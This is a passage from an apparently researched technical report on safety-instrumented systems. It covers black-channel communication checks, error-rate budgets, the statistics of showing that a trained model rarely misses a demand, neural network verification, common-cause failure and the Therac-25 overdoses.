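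In the old system, a missing signal could mean that a controller had ordered a dump or that the fibre had broken, and engineers could not tell which from the signal alone. In the replacement, a controller that withdraws its permit sends a slower signal of about 0.9 megahertz, so engineers can recognise a broken loop. Removing the beam may also become more urgent. CERN's *PDSU to CLIQ DQHDS interlocking via BIS concentrator* identifies the most critical fast failure in the upgraded machine as a spurious trip of a device that protects the magnets. In the worst case, this could cause critical beam losses after five turns, or 450 microseconds, so another protection system would have to act.

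### The black channel

Few plants need to act within microseconds, and most would rather not lay a separate network. They can use an ordinary one as a black channel, which the IEC standard defines as a communication system with at least one element not shown to meet IEC 61508. Engineers add checks in the safety devices at the two ends, which must meet IEC 61508, rather than trying to prove that the cables, switches and radio links are reliable. In a "white channel", the whole network must meet the standard. Brown's *Functional Safety and Communications* (2024) describes communication networks as generally accepted for safety functions in process plants, machinery, infrastructure projects and ships. The next edition of IEC 61508, likely in 2027, will include the black channel, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

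The OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures* sets out the checks for one such protocol, OPC UA Safety. At the gas tank they would work like this:

1. The logic solver requests a reading, includes a sequence number that changes with every request, and starts a timer.
2. The transmitter replies with the pressure, the same sequence number, its own identity code and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the rest of the message.
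3. The logic solver recalculates the checksum. If the results differ, something has corrupted the message.
4. It compares the identity code with the one it expects, which exposes a reading from another tank.
5. It compares the sequence number with the one it sent, which exposes repeated, reordered and inserted messages.
6. If everything matches before the timer runs out, it uses the pressure and sends the next request. It discards any message that fails a check. If no valid reply arrives in time, it closes the valve.

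These regular exchanges act as a heartbeat, like the LHC's permit signal. The transmitter keeps reporting that the pressure is normal, and the valve closes when the reports stop. If the transmitter instead sent a single "stop" message when something went wrong, the network could lose it without anyone noticing.

A single check would miss some dangerous faults. Brown gives the example of a faulty switch that keeps resending old messages. At the tank, the replayed readings would show a normal pressure, with the right identity code and a correct checksum, and they could arrive on schedule. Only the sequence number would be wrong. In another fault, a delay grows slowly, so messages still arrive 10 milliseconds apart but each is a little older than the last. A timer that measured only the gap between messages would miss this. The logic solver starts its timer when it sends the request, so it measures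 the whole round trip without needing the two devices' clocks to be synchronised.

The same checks can work inside a single computer. *Jiao* (2026), a design for robot controllers, treats the memory shared by safety and non-safety programs as a black channel, and messages passed through it carry a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp. A brief anomaly causes only a warning or a retry. If the anomaly persists, the robot moves through restricted states to a safe stop.

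### How many corrupted messages are tolerable

No checksum catches every error, because random damage can produce a message that still matches its checksum. IEC 61784-3 therefore limits how much communication may contribute to a safety function's allowed failure rate. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2022) gives the recommended limit as 1 percent of that rate for all communication in the function together. *Communication PFH* (2023), by PS-cE, an expert on the industrial network PROFINET, applies the 1 percent to each connection separately. On the second reading, a function with one connection from the sensor to the logic and another from the logic to the valve is allowed 2 percent in total.

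A SIL 3 function in frequent or continuous use may have up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so 1 percent is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values. If damage scrambles a message completely, the chance that the checksum still matches is one in 4.3 billion. The tolerable number of corrupted messages is therefore:

10⁻⁹ per hour × 4.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 per hour

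With a message every 10 milliseconds, the receiver handles 360,000 per hour, so roughly one in 84,000 may arrive corrupted.

This calculation is pessimistic in counting every undetected corruption as a dangerous failure. A false reading at the tank would matter only if it looked normal during a real demand, and the next good message would correct it within 10 milliseconds.

In other respects the calculation may be too optimistic. It requires a checksum formula whose chance of missing an error never exceeds one in 4.3 billion, and designers have to verify this for each message length. They usually assume that every bit is equally likely to flip, independently of its neighbours. Real faults often damage several adjacent bits, and IEC added a model for such errors in 2024. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) points out that encryption in the network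 can also violate the assumption. With some ciphers, one wrong bit in the encrypted message scrambles a whole block of the decrypted one. The paper recommends designing for the worst case in the railway standard EN 50159, in which each bit is as likely to be wrong as right.

The calculation also depends on how often corruption occurs. Under the IEC standard, designers must assume that one bit in 100 is wrong unless they can prove a lower rate, according to Doebbert and colleagues. About 63 percent of 100-bit messages would then arrive damaged, or some 230,000 per hour instead of four. Good checksums miss fewer than one in 4.3 billion damaged messages when only a few bits are wrong, but designers have to show this by calculation.

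OPC UA Safety avoids the problem by limiting how often a receiver tolerates faulty messages. Under the SIL 3 setting in the OPC Foundation's *9.4 PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link*, the receiver tolerates one faulty message, but if another arrives within 60 minutes, it switches to fail-safe values until an operator resets it. The receiver detects nearly all corrupted messages, so limiting the detected ones also limits the few it misses. A noisy network therefore causes spurious trips rather than missed ones. The OPC Foundation puts the chance of missing an error at no more than 4 in 10 billion, which at one error per hour uses 40 percent of the SIL 3 allowance.

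For a rarely used function such as the tank's shutdown, the same setting gives a PFD below 0.00000025. The earlier example path, which had no duplicated parts, had a PFD of about 0.018, roughly 70,000 times as high. Accidental corruption on a properly checked network is therefore a very small part of the risk.

Checksums don't protect against sabotage, because anyone who knows the formula can compute a valid one for a false message. IEC 61784-3 leaves security to a separate series of standards, IEC 62443. A shutdown path on a shared network therefore also needs protection against intruders, much more than a dedicated wire in a locked cabinet does.

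### The cost of tripping on silence

In a black channel, the receiver treats most network faults as missing messages and trips the machine if valid messages are missing for too long. The more messages the network loses, the more often the machine stops unnecessarily, so designers usually set the timer to allow for several misses in a row.

A link that sends a message every 10 milliseconds carries 8.64 million a day. If it loses one in 1,000, it loses 8,640 a day. If the losses are independent, one loss in 1,000 is followed directly by another, so a receiver that trips after two consecutive misses would stop the machine about nine times a day. Waiting for a third miss would reduce the rate by another factor of 1,000, to about one spurious trip in four months, but would add 10 milliseconds to the response time.

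Losses on real networks tend to come in bursts, because whatever blocked one message often blocks the next. Suppose the link still loses one message in 1,000 on average, but after each loss the next message has a 50 percent chance of being lost too. The spurious trips then become far more frequent:

| Misses before a trip | Silence allowed | Independent losses | Losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
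| 2 | 20 ms | 9 per day | 2,160 per day |
| 3 | 30 ms | 1 in 4 months | 1,080 per day |
| 4 | 40 ms | 1 in 320 years | 540 per day |
| 20 | 200 ms | Practically never | 1 in 4 months |

A machine that trips a thousand times a day is unusable. To get back to one spurious trip in four months, the designers would have to make the receiver wait for 20 misses in a row. That takes 200 milliseconds, in which a person walking towards a robot gets 32 centimetres closer. Even in much milder bursts, where each loss raises the chance of another to only 10 percent, a receiver that trips after three misses in a row still does so about 78 times a day.

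The average loss rate can therefore be misleading. If a radio link is perfect except when a forklift blocks it for 50 milliseconds three times a day, it loses about 15 of 8.64 million daily messages, a rate nearly 600 times better than one in 1,000. But a receiver that trips after three misses would still stop the machine three times a day. Engineers need to measure how long the longest gaps last and how often they occur, at the site itself and over months that include its busiest and noisiest conditions.

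### Time-sensitive networks and radio

Time-sensitive networking (TSN) is a set of additions to Ethernet that limit delay. Devices synchronise their clocks and switches reserve time for urgent messages, so a large file no longer holds up a pressure reading. TSN can also send copies of a message along two routes, or block a device that transmits more than its share. If each route independently lost one message in 1,000, both copies would be lost only once in a million messages. But a shared power supply or a badly configured switch can disable both routes at once, so the endpoints still need their checks and timers.

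Radio is harder to make predictable because anyone nearby can transmit and objects can move into the signal's path. Doebbert and colleagues report that IO-Link Wireless, a radio system for factory sensors, delivers messages within 5 milliseconds with a failure probability of one in a billion. It covers up to 20 metres and 120 devices, and jumps between frequencies to avoid interference. On the 10-millisecond cycle, a receiver that tripped after a single missed message would cause about one spurious trip every four months. However, this failure probability applies only when the signal is strong and nothing interferes. It leaves out the conditions most likely to cause bursts of missed messages, so it cannot be used to set the timer for a real factory.

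Fifth-generation mobile networks (5G) have a mode designed for high reliability and very low delay. Some safety functions have to respond within about 10 milliseconds, which earlier mobile networks typically could not guarantee. Doebbert and colleagues proposed a testbed to measure how often a safety link over 5G and IO-Link Wireless would fail, with the safety controller running as software inside the 5G system. Their figures for both technologies are design targets, not failure rates from a working plant. These figures justify testing wireless safety links, but not relying on one for a particular machine.

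A wireless emergency stop that uses a black channel has to keep sending "not pressed", and the machine stops if the messages stop. A flat battery, a dead spot or a worker walking out of range therefore stops the machine, which is safe but inconvenient. The system must also know which machine the button belongs to. In the design that Doebbert and colleagues describe, a worker can carry an emergency stop between factory cells, but the button may connect to only one cell at a time and has to disconnect from the old cell before joining the new one. If someone enters a cell by accident, that cell has to go to its safe state.

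### What an ordinary link can carry

An ordinary link can safely carry a permission that expires. The tank's inlet valve may stay open while valid messages keep confirming that the pressure is normal, and it closes if they stop for longer than a set time. That time must fit within the process safety time, and closing the valve must be safe. This is much easier for slow processes. The refinery with 72 seconds to respond could allow several seconds of silence, enough to outlast almost any burst of lost messages, whereas the LHC could not have waited for a single 10-millisecond message.

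An ordinary network link can also carry a request for an additional trip if an independent path already provides all the protection the machine needs. If the request is lost, so is the extra benefit, but the machine is still protected. The link can carry alarms, diagnostics and records too, because the machine's protection does not depend on them either.

An ordinary network link should not carry a lone "stop" command if people depend on its arrival. It is also unsuitable for functions where no response to a lost signal is safe, such as keeping a reactor's cooling running, unless the receiving equipment can continue safely on its own. Messages that block a trip are especially risky because a delayed or replayed copy could block a trip that is needed. If engineers allow such a message at all, it must expire quickly so that losing the link re-enables the trip.

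These rules also apply to a trained model at the far end of a network, but the black channel approach protects messages only in transit. If the model's output wrongly indicates that nobody is near the robot, that message will still arrive with a correct checksum, in the right order and on time. IEC states that adding a safety protocol to an ordinary device does not by itself make it a safety device, and a general-purpose server running a language model is an ordinary device.

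A heartbeat can be misleading for a similar reason. Many programs send their "still alive" messages from a background task that can keep running after the model has frozen, so the receiver keeps getting valid messages that repeat the model's last answer. To prevent this, engineers have to tie each heartbeat to a newly completed calculation on new sensor data, for example by sending the camera image's number with the result. If that number stops advancing, the machine should trip even though the link is still working.

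## How much evidence it takes to show that a trained model will not miss

A model can answer on time, over a link that delivers every message intact, and still be wrong. The most serious argument against using one in a shutdown path is that nobody can show in advance that it will be wrong rarely enough. The argument has three premises:

1. A safety function needs a failure rate that someone has demonstrated.
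2. For a learned component, only statistics can demonstrate that rate, because nobody can read a trained network the way a reviewer reads a short program.
3. The statistics need a larger sample than anyone can collect.

If all three are true, a learned component has no place in a safety function.

The argument is older than the current interest in neural networks. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) made it about complex software of any kind. Both papers considered very strict targets, such as the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliner systems. Most shutdown paths have looser targets, so whether the third premise holds depends on the target.

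### Three divided by the target

Suppose a model misses a fraction p of all demands, so that p is its PFD. The probability that it catches n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, the model has a 90 percent chance of catching 100 demands in a row, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. Its chance of catching 3,000 in a row is only 5 percent. An engineer who has seen 3,000 demands and no miss can therefore reject a PFD of 0.001 or worse with 95 percent confidence. In general:

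(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For functions in continuous use, hours take the place of demands. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give these figures for the limit of each safety integrity level. At 95 percent confidence they are:

| Level | PFD below | Demands without a miss | PFH below | Hours without a dangerous failure |
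|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The gas tank's shutdown path faces at most one demand a year, so collecting enough demands from that tank alone to show that the path meets SIL 3 would take at least 3,000 years.

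Even a model with a true PFD of half the target has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a miss. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a PFD of about 0.000035, nearly 30 times lower than the target. A test plan that allows one miss needs about 4,700 demands, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

Butler and Finelli calculated that if aircraft software is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

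Correcting faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test records from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault they found. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. Retraining a model on the examples it missed may well follow the same pattern.

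### Why test accuracy is not a PFD

Developers usually report a model's accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. Accuracy can be almost meaningless for a shutdown path because demands are rare. The tank's transmitter sends a reading every 10 milliseconds, or about 3.2 billion a year. A single 20-second demand in that year would account for 2,000 of them. A model that never trips would be right on 99.99994 percent of the readings but would miss the demand, so its PFD would be 1.

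A better starting point is the share of demands that the model catches, which machine-learning researchers call recall. But recall measured on a small sample supports only a weak claim. If a model catches all 200 demands in a test, its measured recall is 100 percent, but the engineer can claim only that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.015.

The formula also assumes that demands are independent, and consecutive samples rarely are. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second records 300 while someone spends ten seconds crossing a robot's work area, but those 300 pictures count as one demand. If the model fails to recognise a person in a reflective jacket, it may fail on all 300. A test set of 3,000 such pictures could contain only ten crossings, and detecting the person in all ten would support a PFD no better than 0.26. If the developers split the pictures at random into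 training and test sets, the result is even less informative, because the model will have trained on near-copies of the test pictures.

Separate demands can also be related. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how failures cluster when conditions move into a region that the software handles badly and stay there. For example, a self-driving car may make a series of mistakes after a sudden change in the weather. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

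Finally, the test demands have to resemble those the system will face in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, because a single rare input missing from the records can disable the software. They describe an assessment in which the developer was sure that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Hidden dependencies are harder to exclude in a trained model, because training determines which features of the data the model uses and nobody writes them down.

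A good match on the day of the test can get worse as the plant changes. Engineers can detect this drift in the ordinary readings, which arrive constantly, but it is much harder to tell whether the model still catches demands, because demands are rare. A clean record from the old conditions can therefore stay on file long after it stops being relevant.

### Charging the model's errors to the failure budget

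In existing safety calculations, a function's permitted failure rate covers only random hardware failures. But a trained model has an error rate even when nothing is broken and nobody has made a mistake. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose counting that error rate toward the permitted failure rate, along with hardware failures.

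Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by comparing a single measured number with a fixed limit. The number follows a bell curve in each group. One group consists of demands, and α is the probability that a demand falls on the wrong side of the limit. The developers don't know the true curve for demands, so they estimate its centre and spread from a sample and calculate α from the pessimistic end of each estimate's confidence interval. Each interval has a probability γ of not containing the true value, so the failure probability assigned to the model is α + 2γ.

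For a SIL 1 function, the total PFD must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the model:

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

Half of the model's share thus pays for known errors and half for uncertainty about the estimates.

The same calculation works for the tank, whose shutdown path has a PFD of about 0.018 without duplicated parts. A model could add up to 0.082 before the path lost SIL 1. One that missed one demand in 20 would bring the total to 0.068, still within SIL 1, and about 60 demands without a miss would support that miss rate. With duplicated sensors and valves, the path has a PFD of 0.0022. To keep it in SIL 2, the model's PFD would have to be below 0.0078, which would take about 385 demands without a miss to show. Engineers could use a miss rate measured on a robot or a fusion machine in the same calculation.

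The proposal has two weak points. First, a modest sample is enough in the example only because the developers know that the data follow a bell curve, which is why Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. They challenge researchers to find checkable assumptions that would support a safety argument when all anyone has is a set of points in two groups, with no knowledge of what produced them. Second, a frozen model that misses one kind of demand will miss it every time, whereas a wire breaks at random. The average over many demands is therefore a valid PFD only if the mix of demands stays the same.

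### Conventional software gets in without a number

Under the first premise, learned components must meet a stricter requirement than the standards set for other software. IEC 61508 sets a failure target for the whole safety function but, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, it does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target, and recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has shown the software's reliability to an assessor's satisfaction, although they think this should be routine. Similarly, the aviation guidance quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recommends no methods for predicting software reliability because their results did not deserve confidence.

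Software accepted on this basis has a good record in aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the industry's standard.

This reply weakens the first premise but does little to help trained models. Development methods such as DO-178's rely on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, which cannot be done with a network's weights. *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, from the French industrial safety institute INERIS, concludes that the standard does not suit machine learning. It suggests a new development process, a minimum of transparency, and evidence of robustness from proofs and tests. Even for conventional software, little hard evidence shows how much good practice achieves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation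 of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability they could claim after following its methods.

The reply is also much stronger when a network replaces 100,000 lines of conventional code, whose reliability nobody had measured either, than when it replaces the tank's comparison with high-high, which a technician can check completely.

Some take a position between requiring a reliability figure and ignoring it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline from Britain's nuclear regulator that nobody may assume a probability of failure on demand below 0.0001 for safety-critical software, however good the evidence. A plant that needs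 higher reliability must get it from separate protection.

### Proof in place of sampling

Formal verification challenges the second premise. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network for every input in a given range, so it needs no sample. Suppose the tank's engineers train a small network on pressure, temperature and inflow, hoping that it will trip earlier than the high-high limit would. They could ask a verifier whether the network always trips when the pressure is above high-high, whatever the temperature and inflow. It would work with ranges instead of single numbers:

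1. It takes the full range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, the limits between which each neuron's output must lie.
2. If every output within the final limits means "trip", the proof is complete.
3. If not, the limits may simply be too loose. The verifier searches for an actual input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it splits the problem into smaller ranges, or into cases where a particular neuron is on or off, and repeats the calculation for each.

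The splitting can take a very long time. Three hundred neurons that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular network designs, so no known method is fast in every case.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The first proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property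 held in 139 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 47.

The competition's other tasks give a good picture of what is now possible. The last column shows the best result by a single verifier.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Holds in every state within set bounds (2 to 6 variables) | 12 of 12 |
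| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small changes to one picture | 36 of 45, none proved |
| Pictures of 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Label survives tiny changes to one picture | 178 of 200 |
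| VGG16, a large image network | 138 million | Label survives changes to selected pixels of one picture | 18 of 18 |

These results show that formal verification of narrow properties can be practical beyond the few thousand neurons that Levy and Perl give as its limit. How many inputs may vary, and how far, can matter more than the size of the network. But the large image networks passed only because each proof covered slight changes to a single picture. A proof that one photograph of a worker keeps its label when the pixels change a little does not cover the next photograph. The proofs for control tasks are closer to what a shutdown path needs because they cover every state within the bounds, but those networks are tiny. Verifiers cannot handle large general-purpose models. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes the networks they can handle as far smaller than any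 of these models.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition, including the overall winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a chip with limited precision. The KOTO network's overflowing registers are a fault of this kind, because a proof about the exact arithmetic would have been correct and the chip would still have given six wrong scores.

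The largest obstacle is usually specifying the property to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. "Trip above high-high" is easy to specify, but a simple comparison already implements it, and keeping that comparison beside the network would give the same assurance with less effort. Nobody can write a formula for "there is a person in this picture", which is why engineers train a network to find one. Verification is therefore most useful for partial properties. For example, engineers might prove that a rise in pressure never changes the network's answer from "trip" to "no trip". This proof would rule out one kind of missed trip, and testing would have to cover the others.

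Proving that a model has a property does not show that it does its job well. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, combined a trained network with machine-checked proofs. The study did not evaluate how well the network chose doses, because it aimed only to show that training could produce a network that met the specification. It also reports that the work took a lot of time and that a bug in the solver could invalidate the result.

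### How far testing can reach

The third premise fails for the lower levels. Thirty demands without a miss support SIL 1 and 300 support SIL 2, and process plants mostly need only these two levels. If the model may use only a tenth of the budget, it needs 300 demands for SIL 1 and 3,000 for SIL 2. Engineers can still reach these numbers if they can create demands instead of waiting for them.

For a robot, people can stage the tests by walking into its work area. At two minutes each, 300 walks take ten hours, but they would be far from independent if the same two technicians did them all in the same light. Nobody would over-pressurise a real gas tank 300 times, so a plant needs a simulator. If each simulated upset takes ten minutes, one computer can run 3,000 in three weeks.

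Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 that 16 days of testing would be enough, even for their one-in-a-billion target, if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They thought this would seldom help, because slow systems usually need longer tests and someone has to judge whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought the doubt would then be about the simulator and the method of judging the answers. If one real demand in 100 is of a kind that the simulator never produces, no number of simulated demands can rule out a probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

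Functions in continuous use are much harder to test. A thousand robots would need 3.4 years to collect 30 million hours, and they would have to run the same frozen model in similar surroundings throughout. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the operators must detect every failure. If a robot fails to recognise someone who happens to step out of its way, the failure will not appear in the log unless a second sensor recorded the event.

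A small sample can also reveal more if we assume how the rare failures are distributed. Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, which makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time. If the scores fit a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability of a score high enough to cause an error, even if the sample contains no errors. On ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's results differed from an exact count by less than 1 percent, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. If that means one percentage point, the difference could be ten times the SIL 3 allowance. The estimate also depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption does not always hold.

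### What prior evidence is worth

An assessor rarely starts from nothing. The developers may have built similar models before, or proved some properties of this one. Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with the test results, and a strong prior can reduce the number of tests. But it is hard to justify an exact prior probability for every possible PFD. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started a line of work that asks the expert for much less. In the simplest version that Salako and Zhao describe, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the PFD is no worse than some design goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After n demands without a miss, the confidence that the PFD is within the required limit b is at least:

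θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Take a required limit of 0.001 and a design goal of 0.0001. To reach 95 percent confidence, the assessor needs the following number of demands:

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Demands without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5,710 |
| 50 percent | 3,270 |
| 80 percent | 1,730 |
| 90 percent | 830 |
| 95 percent | 0 |

An assessor who gives the model an even chance of meeting its goal needs slightly more than the 3,000 tests the simple rule requires. Prior evidence saves a lot of testing only when it is already strong, and the conclusion then rests mostly on that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. Someone who wants to show a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand hours, must essentially believe the figure before testing starts.

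A long track record could supply that belief. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product of a process will meet its goal at (n + 1)/(n + 2), if all n earlier products met theirs and the assessor knows nothing else. Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent. This evidence counts only if the new model is similar to the earlier ones and someone has shown, with a large sample for each, that the earlier ones met their goals.

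Salako and Zhao show that when an assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent and starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run without failures eventually lowers that confidence. A reliable system would produce such a run, but so would an unreliable one whose failures come in rare clusters, if no cluster had started yet. In some cases, a few isolated failures give more confidence than none, because they are evidence against clustering. The more recent *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what a plant's owner wants to know.

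Retraining produces a different model, so the 3,000 demands that the old one caught no longer count directly as evidence for the new one. The assessor can argue that the new version is no worse, but a change that fixes one error can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Engineers can rerun the same 3,000 simulated demands within weeks, but if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, a clean run shows only that it can handle those demands.

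## Why protection is kept separate from control

An interlock exists for the case in which the controller is wrong, so whatever causes the controller's error must not also disable the interlock. Thousands of test demands can show how often a learned interlock fails when tested on its own, but not whether it tends to fail at the same time as the controller.

*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) applies this argument to AI in process plants. Process safety engineers assume that every operator, sensor and program will be wrong at some point, and check whether the process stays safe when that happens. Koelemij would let AI optimise and advise, but not change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

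Separation matters in the gas tank example because a shared cause of failure would make missed trips much more frequent. The earlier estimate of one missed trip in about 2,300 years, for a demand every ten years and a PFD of 0.0044, assumes that the controller and the interlock fail independently. If every demand came from a controller failure, and one such failure in 20 had a cause that also disabled the interlock, the interlock would miss a trip about once in 185 years. Testing it twice as often would halve the PFD but lengthen that interval only to about 192 years.

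### Common-cause failure

In the nuclear industry's definition, a common-cause failure occurs when two or more components are in a fault state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that the term still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of the 2003 blackout in North America, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar.

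If the tank's controller and interlock were both learned and shared training data, sensors, hardware, a supplier or updates, the same fault could make both fail.

Training data is the least visible of these. If engineers train both models on the plant's own records, and those records contain no case of the outlet freezing during maximum inflow, neither model has had an example to learn from. The controller may then keep the inlet open while the interlock fails to trip. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured shared errors in language models from three companies. On 568 forecasting questions, the models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper offers overlapping training data as one explanation, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture.

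A transmitter stuck at a normal reading misleads every model that uses it, however different the models are. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) similarly argues that diversity among AI agents does not help if they all work from the same faulty evidence.

Shared hardware can slow down as well as fail. In the DIII-D tests, small models had to wait for large ones on a shared graphics processor. A controller that computes more when the process is upset could similarly delay an interlock on the same hardware, just when the interlock is likely to be needed.

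Buying models from two suppliers protects against shared errors less than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Exam questions are very different from pressure readings, but a plant that buys two brands has the same difficulty finding out whether the models are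 different.

Updating both models on the same day can introduce a fault into both, for example through a shared software library. Updating them some weeks apart leaves time for a fault to appear in one while the other still works.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with no learned components, is the classic case of software replacing hardware interlocks. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

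The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven machines, each of which could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter evened out the X-rays. The filter also absorbed much of the X-ray output, so the electron beam had to be about 100 times as strong as in electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. The main hazard was that the strong beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

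The Therac-20, an earlier model, could work without its computer, which was added for convenience. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied on software for many of the checks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

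Leveson and Turner describe two faults in the software. The first was discovered at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and checked for edits only during the first part of that time, so it missed the correction. One part of the program moved the turntable to match the new entry, while another kept the beam settings for the old one. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescription, because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed, which turned the beam on again.

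The second fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte counter was not zero. On every 256th pass the counter rolled over to zero, and the software skipped the check. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the position for aligning the patient, where neither the target nor the filter was in the beam's path.

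A normal single dose was about 200 rad, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. The doses in the table are later estimates.

| Accident | Dose (rad) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000 | Loss of a breast and the use of one arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
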